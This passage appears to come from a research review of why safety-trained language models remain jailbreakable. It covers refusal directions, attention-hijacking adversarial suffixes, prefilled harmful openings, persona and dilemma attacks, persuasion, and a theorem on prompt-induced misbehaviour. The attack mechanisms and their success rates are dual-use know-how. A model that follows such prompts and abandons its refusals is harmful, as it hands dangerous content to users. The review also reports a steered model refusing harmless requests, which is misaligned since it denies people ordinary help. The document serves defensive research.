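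They also found a strong correlation in classifiers without an added narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps a network's weights small, can make the network use fewer of its dimensions. As the researchers increased weight decay, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis studied versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had received different amounts of training against adversarial images. They couldn't measure superposition directly because nobody knows the network's true features, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a layer's activations using a small number of learned directions. The approximations were more accurate for more robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, although activations could become easier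 to approximate for other reasons.

The autoencoders also showed that, in the last stage of the network, normal images activated 126 features on average and images from a strong, many-step attack activated 351. We would expect this if attacks work by activating many features that interfere. But images from a weaker, one-step attack activated 128, so attacks don't always raise the count so clearly.

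Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against the simplest version of the account. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but measured superposition by how evenly a layer spreads its activity over features. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activity, and the layer has $N$ neurons, then

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

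If four features have equal shares of the activity, the effective number of features, $F$, is 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, that is 2 effective features per neuron in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

In several kinds of image classifier, Bereska and colleagues found that training a network against attacks could raise this number even as the network became more robust. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, such training should reduce it. The number tended to rise in networks that were large for a simple task and fall in networks that were small for a difficult one.

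The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may come from the measurements, since both studies had to estimate features with autoencoders and neither measured the overlaps that an attacker would use. A network could represent more features and still be more robust if the features were better arranged. But less superposition does not always mean more robustness.

### How strange does the input have to be?

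The explanation based on counting bits and the one based on interference between features have different implications for out-of-distribution inputs. In Fort's theory, which counts bits, an ordinary prompt works as well as a strange one if the attacker has enough choices. Attackers end up with strange prompts because the space they search is mostly gibberish.

Interference is most useful to an attacker when it comes from combinations of features that are rare in the training data, which Stevinson and colleagues describe as "combinations natural data never produces". Training penalises a network for interference that causes errors on its data, so features that often occur together tend to end up with little harmful overlap. Features that never occur together can overlap with almost no increase in the training loss, much as the loss does not determine a model's behaviour on strings that never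 occur. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that ordinary training keeps interference low on average, while training against attacks keeps it low in the worst case.

Here the novelty lies in new combinations of familiar parts, which fits Pfau's idea of useful circuits in pathological combinations. Such inputs do not necessarily have high perplexity. An adversarial image looks normal to people, and a fluent prompt could in principle also activate an unusual mixture of features. A string of rare tokens might activate no combination that matters. If interference is the cause, perplexity would be a poor guide to which prompts are dangerous, as the experiments with perplexity filters suggest.

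The accounts also differ on what wider layers would do. If the number of features stayed the same, wider layers would let a model spread them out and reduce interference. But wider models probably also learn more features, so the effect on interference is hard to predict. By Fort's count, the longer vectors in wider layers give more control to an attacker who can change them, but not to one who can only choose tokens.

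All the experiments that link superposition to attacks used toy networks or image classifiers. Fort used language models, as did Kuratov and colleagues, but neither study tested refusals. A direct test of interference would take a safety-trained model and compare successful suffixes with failed ones of equal length and perplexity. If interference is responsible, the successful suffixes should activate features that each overlap slightly with whatever makes the model refuse and together suppress it, and removing those features should restore the refusal.

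## How do successful prompts stop a model from refusing?

A successful suffix makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even though most of the tokens are the same with and without the suffix. By comparing activations in the two cases, researchers have found part of what changes inside the model.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chatbots with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

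$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^{\text{harmless}})$$

If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), so the two groups would differ only in the first number. The calculation gives one candidate direction for each layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that controlled refusals best on a separate set of instructions and called it the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses nearly the same calculation on newer models such as Qwen3-8B.

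Arditi and colleagues changed the activations to test whether the direction affects refusal, since a difference between averages does not show that it does. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. One refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the drop in refusals did not come from general damage to the models.

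However, refusal does not depend only on this direction. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in another test, but to only 22.6% when its default safety instructions preceded the request. It is also unclear what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues point out that it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examined one optimised suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. It tested 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The requests strongly activated the refusal direction at the last token, whether alone or with a random suffix. With the optimised suffix, the activation fell to about the level of harmless requests.

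Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their weights separately. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. When the optimised suffix was added, they attended to it instead and contributed much less. At least in these heads, the refusal signal seems to be missing rather than cancelled by the kind of interference superposition allows.

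### Suffixes that dominate attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this shift on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used Zou and colleagues' search method to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

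To find out where adversarial suffixes act, one study took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked later parts of the text from attending to the suffix. Nearly every jailbreak failed when the template tokens just before the reply could not attend to it. Blocking attention from the other parts stopped only some of the jailbreaks.

The suffix evidently does more than make the model begin its reply by agreeing. When the researchers repeated the test with an agreeing opening already in place, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

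They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed attempts at the same requests. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded, so most of a jailbreak's effect comes through a few token positions.

To measure how much the suffix contributes there, let $Y$ be the vector that attention adds at the last template token in some layer, and $Y_T$ the part of it that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The group's dominance is

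$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The dominance values of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose $Y$ is (4, 0), where the suffix contributes (3.6, 1) and the request contributes (0.4, −1). The suffix then has a dominance of 0.9 and the request has 0.1.

The optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other additions, including random text, historical facts, formatting instructions and a readable jailbreak. In some layers they supplied almost the whole vector, and the request contributed very little. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, but the correlation across 350 suffixes was only 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest, so other factors could also matter.

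If dominance causes the jailbreaks, reducing it should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight, and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. This can be done without knowing whether the message contains a suffix or where it begins.

| Model | Suffix attacks that succeeded before | After |
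|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The suffixes' success rate fell by more than half on every modified model, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that making activations more ordinary restores refusals, as we would expect if the suffixes work because they are unfamiliar inputs. But the suffixes came from searches against the unmodified models, and a search against the modified ones might find suffixes that work in some other way.

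### Which suffixes transfer, and to which requests?

The suffix transfer that Ball and colleagues studied also depends on the refusal direction. For a request $x$ and suffix $s$, they define the suffix's push as the drop in activation along the direction $r$:

$$\text{push} = h(x)\cdot r - h(x,s)\cdot r$$

Researchers tested whether suffixes that push a model more strongly away from refusal succeed more often. For each of four models, they used 990,000 pairs of requests and suffixes, excluding the request each suffix was made for. Stronger pushes tended to succeed more often on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. Multiplying the odds by 35 would raise a 1% chance of success to about 26%.

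Some requests also activate the refusal direction only weakly even without a suffix, which should make them easier to jailbreak. When the researchers looked at this activation alone, the link was clear only in Vicuna. When they also accounted for the suffix's effects, it appeared in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 as well, but not in Llama 3.2. When they reworded requests, the versions that activated the direction more were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of only −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen. Weak refusal activation seems to explain a small part of why jailbreaks succeed, and how much it explains depends on the model.

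Push is a much better predictor, but this is less informative than it may seem because Ball and colleagues measured it just before the reply begins. By then, whether the model will refuse may already be largely determined, so a strong push could be little more than an early sign of the outcome. The result still shows that suffixes made for different requests succeed in a similar way.

This could help explain why some nonsense also works on other models. A suffix's push predicted whether suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen, but too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 to test the reverse. If refusal in separately trained models depends on the same few template tokens attending to the request, a string that draws attention away from the request in one model might do so in another. It would still be unclear why the same string draws attention in both.

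### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi and colleagues looked at the next step, the writing of the answer. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how differently a safety-trained model and its base version predicted each token. For the $k$-th token of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, the difference is

$$D_k = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

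where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before that token. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

Safety training can make a model look safe by changing only the probability of a harmful answer's first token. Cutting that probability from 50% to 0.05% makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely. But if the first token appears anyway, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before safety training.

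Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than to open its reply with a refusal. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Preference-based training scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, they rarely contain harmful text further on for the training to penalise.

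Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful output 42.1% of the time when its reply was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with the first forty. A half-written harmful answer is presumably out of distribution for safety training but not for pretraining, so this looks like mismatched generalisation triggered by text in the reply rather than in the prompt.

Search-based suffixes exploit the same weakness, since the search usually looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. The success rate of the suffix search fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, which suggests that a good part of its success, though not all, had depended on the opening.

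In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied why a model is so likely to comply when its response begins with agreement. Forcing Qwen2.5-1.5B to begin this way reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The forced opening cannot have changed what the model had computed while reading the request, since earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. A simple classifier could still identify the request as harmful from the activations at the end of the prompt.

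Kwon then added a direction associated with harmfulness back into the activations during the reply. Adding it over the first half of a short stretch of the reply restored refusals in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it over the whole stretch. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at twice the strength. The model can apparently still switch to refusing several tokens into the reply, but not much later. Random directions also restored some refusals, 14% on average in a similar test, so disruption of the activations probably accounts for part of the 42%.

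In a base model without safety training, preventing the early part of the reply from attending to the agreeing opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening therefore seems to work mostly through ordinary text continuation rather than by attacking a safety mechanism. Most of the models tested were small, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still refused 24% of requests after a forced opening.

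### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately in 2025. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and showed that the two directions have separate effects.

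*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both directions to compare three readable kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for successful prompts at a late layer where the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| The model is asked to play a persona | active | suppressed |
| Another model rewords the request | suppressed | active |
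| The request is disguised as computer code | suppressed | suppressed |

The prompts in the middle row are hard to reconcile with the view that refusal depends on a single direction, because they succeeded while the refusal direction was active. Chua and colleagues also examined the activations as the model wrote its harmful answer. The signs of harm and refusal came back strongly with personas and rewording, and more weakly with code. The researchers suggest that the model was already committed to the answer by then.

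*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the clearest signal of harm lies in the template tokens that open the model's turn, not in the text it generates. Inserting these tokens again partway through an answer gave a clearer signal the later they were inserted. So a model may have information that an answer is harmful but make little use of it when it picks the next word.

### Refusal-escape directions

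Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a theory of how an input can keep its harmful meaning while the model stops refusing. They treat a prompt as the set of vectors that the model looks up for its tokens, and suppose that these can change by any amount. Some small changes alter the harmful request that the model takes the prompt to contain, and others leave it as it was. A refusal-escape direction is a change that leaves the perceived meaning intact and shifts the model towards answering:

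$$R(X) = P_{\perp}\big(J(X)^\top Y\big)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt's vectors, and $Y$ is a direction in the model's final activations that points from refusing towards answering. $J(X)$ describes how small changes to the prompt alter those activations, so $J(X)^\top Y$ is the change to the prompt that increases answering fastest. $P_{\perp}$ removes the part of that change that affects the perceived meaning. If the fastest change is (3, 4) and only the first number affects the meaning, the refusal-escape direction is (0, 4).

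If a model's refusals depended only on a request's meaning, $R(X)$ would be zero for every harmful prompt. Chen and colleagues argue that this is hard to achieve without making the model less useful. Some contributions to $R(X)$ come from fixed features of the architecture, such as each layer adding its output to its input. In their account, the attention and feed-forward units have to cancel these contributions while also producing the model's answers to harmless requests.

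The proof relies on two main assumptions. First, near any harmful prompt, the perceived meaning depends, to a first approximation, only on certain directions of change. Second, the model's computations are smooth in a strong sense, so that their behaviour in a small region determines their behaviour throughout a larger one. Polynomials have this property, because a polynomial's values on a short interval determine its values everywhere.

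Suppose the units exactly cancel every refusal-escape direction throughout a region of harmful prompts. Under the smoothness assumption, this also determines their behavior on harmless prompts in the surrounding region. If useful answers to those harmless prompts require different behavior, no setting of the model's parameters can both cancel the directions exactly and produce the useful answers.

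The trade-off exists only if the two demands conflict, which Chen and colleagues think is likely but do not prove for any actual model. They also acknowledge that a defence may not need to make $R(X)$ exactly zero. A model with very weak escape directions could be safe enough in practice, though the theorem gives no estimate of how much usefulness it would lose. Attackers also have to choose from a fixed list of tokens, so they may be unable to follow a direction that exists in theory.

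Chen and colleagues moved gradually from harmful prompts to successful jailbreaks on five models, using five attack methods. Nearly all of the measured shift towards answering lay along refusal-escape directions. This is weak support for the theory. A prompt's vectors can change in many thousands of directions, and they counted only one as affecting the harmful meaning, so almost any change would have counted as preserving it. They list comparisons with failed jailbreaks and harmless edits as future work.

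### More than one mechanism

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods on 300 harmful requests. For five open models, they trained probes on the activations at a prompt's last token to predict whether the attempt would succeed. On attempts made with methods seen in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate for every model and over 80% accurate for three.

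When Kirch and colleagues left one method out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe. The highest figures came from Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different methods exploit different features. Part of the drop could also come from differences in how often the methods succeed, since a probe trained on a more even mix of successes and failures would be less accurate on a method that almost always fails or almost always works.

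They also found signs that the features are nonlinear. A linear probe adds up the activations with fixed weights, so it detects a single direction. A nonlinear probe can respond to combinations, such as one activation being high only when another is low. The researchers used both kinds to guide changes to the activations. Without changes, the models complied with 21.0% of harmful requests on average. The best nonlinear probe could raise this to 41.0% or lower it to 4.8%, while a linear probe moved it only to 27.8% or 15.2%.

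Other results suggest that more than one direction can control refusal. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that a cone of directions can do so. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as safety refusals and admissions that a task is beyond the model, and found that they differ. Yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

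*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that six varied jailbreaks all reduced activation along a single refusal direction, by up to 83%. Removing that direction alone disabled refusal in four models, regardless of what other directions were available.

These findings are easier to reconcile if many causes lead to the same result. A persona, a disguised request and a gibberish suffix could each disturb different features early on, but all leave the refusal direction less active by the time the reply starts. Probes trained to predict success would then predict poorly on a new method, even though most methods have a similar final effect. The reworded prompts that Chua and colleagues studied are an exception, because they succeeded while the refusal direction was still active. Kirch and colleagues also do not rule out universal features that their probes could not detect.

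### A rival explanation or a missing step?

Research on refusal mechanisms describes what fails inside a model, while the OOD explanation addresses why training left it able to fail. Both can be right. Safety training may have built a mechanism that reads the request from a few template tokens, and may not have included text that competes for attention at those tokens as strongly as an optimised suffix does. The mechanism would then work on ordinary prompts and fail when such a suffix is added.

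*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) detects outlier prompts by measuring how closely their activations align with the refusal direction in each layer. Prompts with optimised suffixes had a median Mahalanobis distance of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for plain harmful and harmless prompts. Their alignment with the refusal direction is therefore unusual, but these distances do not show whether their activations are unusual in other ways.

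The findings conflict with the stronger claim that strangeness itself stops a model from refusing. In the test by Arditi and colleagues, random suffixes left the refusal direction active, and in the tests by Ben-Tov and colleagues, random text did not dominate attention as optimised suffixes did. Readable jailbreaks can also suppress the refusal direction. A prompt seems to stop refusal by having a particular effect on the tokens just before the reply, and strange strings may just give a search more ways to produce that effect.

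Neither comparison matched the random text to the optimised suffixes by perplexity, so some difference in strangeness could remain.

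## Do models give way because they are pulled between conflicting aims?

Many readable jailbreaks contain no strange text. They make a request the model can interpret correctly and add some pressure or reason to answer it. The main explanation for their success is that training gives a model several aims, which a prompt can bring into conflict. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives and name three: continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

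An attacker can exploit conflicting aims by adding a harmless-looking instruction about how the reply should begin or which words it may use. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to comply. Once the reply has opened agreeably, the aim of continuing text plausibly also makes a refusal less likely, as in Kwon's experiments. The content of the instruction matters. When Wei and colleagues reversed rules that had discouraged refusal language, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers to any of the test requests. The reversed rules were presumably about as unusual as the originals, so strangeness alone does not explain the difference.

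A model can answer a prompt even if its tendency to refuse is as strong as before. Suppose only two ways of opening a response matter, and the model gives a refusal a score of 6 and an agreeing opening a score of 1. Softmax then makes refusal 99.3% probable. If a prompt raises the agreeing opening's score to 8 without changing the refusal's score, the probability of refusal falls to about 12%. The reworded prompts that Chua and colleagues studied may work this way, since they succeeded while the refusal direction was still active.

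Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not resolve the conflict, because it comes from what training optimises. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found signs of this conflict in reward models, which score replies during preference-based training. Reward models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently match those trained for only one.

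### Continuation against refusal

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the conflict inside two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared two versions of a prompt that differed only in the position of a short phrase inviting an answer. The models usually refused when the phrase was inside the user's message, but answered much more often when it came just after the message, where the model's own reply begins.

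The researchers swapped the activations of one attention head at a time between the two versions and measured the effect on the predicted next token. In Llama 2, a few heads in the middle and late layers had most of the influence. The researchers set each of the top ten heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if jailbreaks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if jailbreaks succeeded less often. As a further check, they multiplied the heads' outputs by five. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 2.

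| Set of harmful requests | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The safety heads and continuation heads were likely to show opposite effects, because the researchers had sorted them by their effect on attack success. A comparison with random heads is more informative. Favouring the safety heads over the continuation heads at every token cut attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%, while the same procedure with random heads cut it only to 53%.

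The safety heads seem to have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge whether requests were harmful, answering with an acceptance word for "harmful" and a refusal word for "harmless". Removing the safety heads lowered Llama 2's detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, removing them changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold lowered detection from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused when the task called for an acceptance word.

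Replies in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, so the results mainly concern how answers begin. The experiments did not include role play or optimised suffixes. Text placed at the start of a reply is also the kind of pressure most likely to involve continuation, and a sympathetic story in a user's message may work differently.

### Conflicts between norms

Raphaël Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea philosophically. A normative conflict arises when an agent's norms require two actions that it cannot both perform. Developers generally want chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms conflict when helping someone or telling the truth would cause harm. Millière recognises that attacks can also disguise a request, supply examples of compliance or assign the model a role, but he considers exploiting conflicts between norms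 the most effective method of attack and the hardest to prevent.

People face such conflicts too, for example when breaking a promise would prevent a serious accident. Millière argues that people can resolve most of these conflicts by deliberating about which norm matters more in the circumstances. Preference-based training, by contrast, produces what Millière calls shallow alignment. It reinforces particular kinds of reply to particular kinds of prompt, and when a prompt activates two of these learned tendencies, the model follows whichever one the wording makes stronger.

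One objection is that models fall for absurd stories because they don't understand the world well enough to notice the absurdity. Millière replies that some successful stories are quite plausible, and that the conflict would remain even if they were true. Models can also recognise that a story is absurd when asked about it.

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) is less hopeful about deliberation, arguing that many conflicts between values are irreducible. That may be true, but a request for instructions to build a weapon is rarely a hard case, even when it comes with a sad story.

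Millière gives examples of successful attacks but no success rates for different kinds. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, tested the idea on models that reason before answering. They added dilemmas, such as a claim that refusal would put someone in danger, to harmful requests from five benchmarks. They stated each dilemma in one sentence, without a surrounding story. On QwQ-32B, plain requests succeeded 1.5% to 23.5% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while requests with dilemmas succeeded 36.5% to 44% of the time. The prompts with dilemmas also had an unusual format, but the same format without dilemmas succeeded only 1.5% to 19% of the time.

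This is good evidence that the dilemmas mattered more than the format. They had less effect on Llama-Nemotron, which already answered many of the plain requests. Attack success rates on that model rose by 9 to 17.5 percentage points. Attacks on three models with stronger safety training succeeded 3% of the time or less on average, even with added conflicts, so a conflict between norms does not guarantee a successful attack.

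### Are people harder to manipulate?

Social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money, access or information, often exploits similar conflicts. An employee may have to choose between following security rules and helping a colleague who seems to be in trouble. Millière accepts that such tricks work, especially on people who are hurried or stressed, but says people are far more resilient than models and can learn to resist them.

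Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten campaigns of simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months, and concluded in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that the training had limited value. Employees who had recently completed the annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails, according to UC San Diego Today's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

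In the experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a human partner and with an AI that hid that it was an AI, and they ended up trusting the AI more. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), the AI obtained compliance 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. Millière could reply that people who click on a link in a hurry haven't deliberated, but that wouldn't apply to these participants, who had a week to think.

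Models do poorly as well. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested 11 models as agents on tasks in Chinese. The attack success rate was lowest on GPT-6, at 16.9%, and highest on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, at 84.3%. These figures can't be compared directly with those for people, because the tasks differ. The agents rarely verified what they were told, with an average verification rate of about 14.5%. GPT-6's rate was no higher, at 13.8%, and the study suggests that it resisted through general caution. A model may therefore resist manipulation without much of the careful checking that Millière expects of a deliberating employee.

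Models also respond to some of the same persuasion techniques as people. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Call Me A Jerk* that techniques such as appeals to authority raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. The control prompts matched the persuasive ones in length, tone and context, as Schneier (2025) notes in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 126,000 conversations with three newer reasoning models. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*.

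### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the conflict in terms of probability. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved, so that the probability of a text $s$ is

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the badly behaved component $P_-$ before any prompt. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

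$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. After six sentences the odds are about even, and after nine they are about a thousand to one in favour of the bad component. If better safety training made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

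The theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and has three conditions:

- The bad component has some weight, so $\alpha$ is above zero.
- Its average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- The two components never become too alike. However much text the bad component has produced, its next sentence favours it over the good component by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities.

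There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any small $\varepsilon$ above zero, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

In the example, $\beta$ is about $\log 10$, or 2.3, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives just under nine sentences. The theorem implies that a prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its bad component. That component might misbehave only some of the time, so the theorem does not imply that a prompt can make every possible behaviour nearly certain.

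Because nobody can extract the true components from a real model, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it and gave them to the ordinary chatbot. About three sentences were enough to shift the chatbot's behaviour, and a standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. But disagreeableness may well be easier to bring out than dangerous instructions.

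Commenters on an AI safety forum have disputed how relevant the theorem is to real jailbreaks. One objected that it shows only that a model can be made to repeat what it would sometimes say anyway, and that a harmful output could be too improbable ever to appear. This underestimates the theorem, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. The same commenter also argued that a harmful input may exist but be too hard to find, like a good password. This second objection is stronger, because the proof builds its prompt by sampling from the bad component, which an attacker can only approximate.

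The conditions may also fail for a well-trained chatbot. Any model can be written as a mixture, but perhaps not as one whose bad component stays both bad and distinguishable after every prompt. A chatbot's input marks which text comes from the user, so training could teach the model that a user's bad behaviour is little evidence about how it should reply.

### Which character is answering?

The components can also represent characters. One of the forum commenters argues that a model can portray many characters, and that training makes a helpful and harmless assistant the usual one. On this view, a role-play jailbreak switches the model to a character with no objection to the request, without changing how the assistant character behaves. The commenter thinks that other jailbreaks keep the assistant character but deceive it with a story that would justify answering if it were true.

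The persona prompts that Chua and colleagues studied fit this view, since they suppressed the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, as one might expect of a character that recognises harm and doesn't mind it. The view explains gibberish suffixes less well, because they contain neither a character nor a story. One could test it by asking the model an unrelated question after a successful jailbreak. The answer should change if the prompt gave the model a new character, but not if it supplied a story that justified a single request.

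Another participant in the discussion replied that the safety of the whole model is what matters. For someone who receives dangerous instructions, it makes little difference which character wrote them.

### Is a conflict just another rare combination?

Someone who blames out-of-distribution inputs can reply that these conflicts are unusual inputs too. Safety data probably contains many harmful requests but few that seem cruel to refuse, so such a request could be unfamiliar even if all its words are ordinary. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that attack techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed together because safety training doesn't cover the combination. Millière grants that far-fetched stories fall outside the usual range of harmful requests, but says that this "merely facilitates" exploiting the conflict.

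The reply has some merit. Even a plain harmful request sets helpfulness against harmlessness, and safety-trained models usually refuse it, so conflict alone is not enough to make them give way. Perhaps training has resolved only the familiar conflicts. Or perhaps a jailbreak simply adds more pressure on one side, as in the example with scores of 6 and 8.

But rarity does not explain why an unusual combination produces a harmful answer instead of an unnecessary refusal. In the formula of Wolf and colleagues, a prompt that is equally improbable under both components leaves the odds unchanged, and it shifts them toward the bad component only if it is more probable under that component than under the good one. The rarity explanation would also be circular if we called a conflict rare only after it had produced a harmful answer. The conflict account has a similar weakness, since we could describe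 any harmful answer as helpfulness outweighing a competing aim.

The two accounts make different predictions when pressure and unfamiliarity come apart:

| Prompt | If conflict is the cause | If unfamiliarity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A common conflict with strong pressure to answer | the model often answers | the model usually refuses |
| A strange input with no added pressure | the model usually refuses | the model sometimes answers |

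The persuasion experiments seem to support the conflict explanation, because appeals to authority raised compliance even though they are common in human writing, but such appeals may be rare in safety data. The test by Arditi and colleagues also supports it, because random suffixes, which are strange but add no pressure to comply, left the refusal direction active. Evidence against it comes from Jain and colleagues, whose small models carried out unsafe tasks when a prompt used a task token that safety training had left out, although nothing in the prompt pressed them to comply.

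A better test would include some kinds of conflict in an open model's safety training and leave out others that had been equally effective beforehand. If only the omitted kinds still made the model give way, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. Conflict would be the better explanation if the included kinds also worked whenever the pressure was strong enough. The safety-strengthened models that Liu and colleagues tested resisted nearly all the conflicts, but we would need to know whether their training had included similar conflicts to tell which explanation this supports.

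## Does broader training or more reasoning remove the weakness?

Defences can help to test the explanations, because each implies different results. If the cause is that safety training covers too few kinds of input, training on strange inputs should help, first against the kinds it includes and then more widely. If the cause is the geometry of the mapping, a model should lose some other ability as it becomes more robust. If the cause is conflicting aims, reasoning before answering should help most against fluent attacks, which often rely on pressure and excuses.

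### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give its objective as

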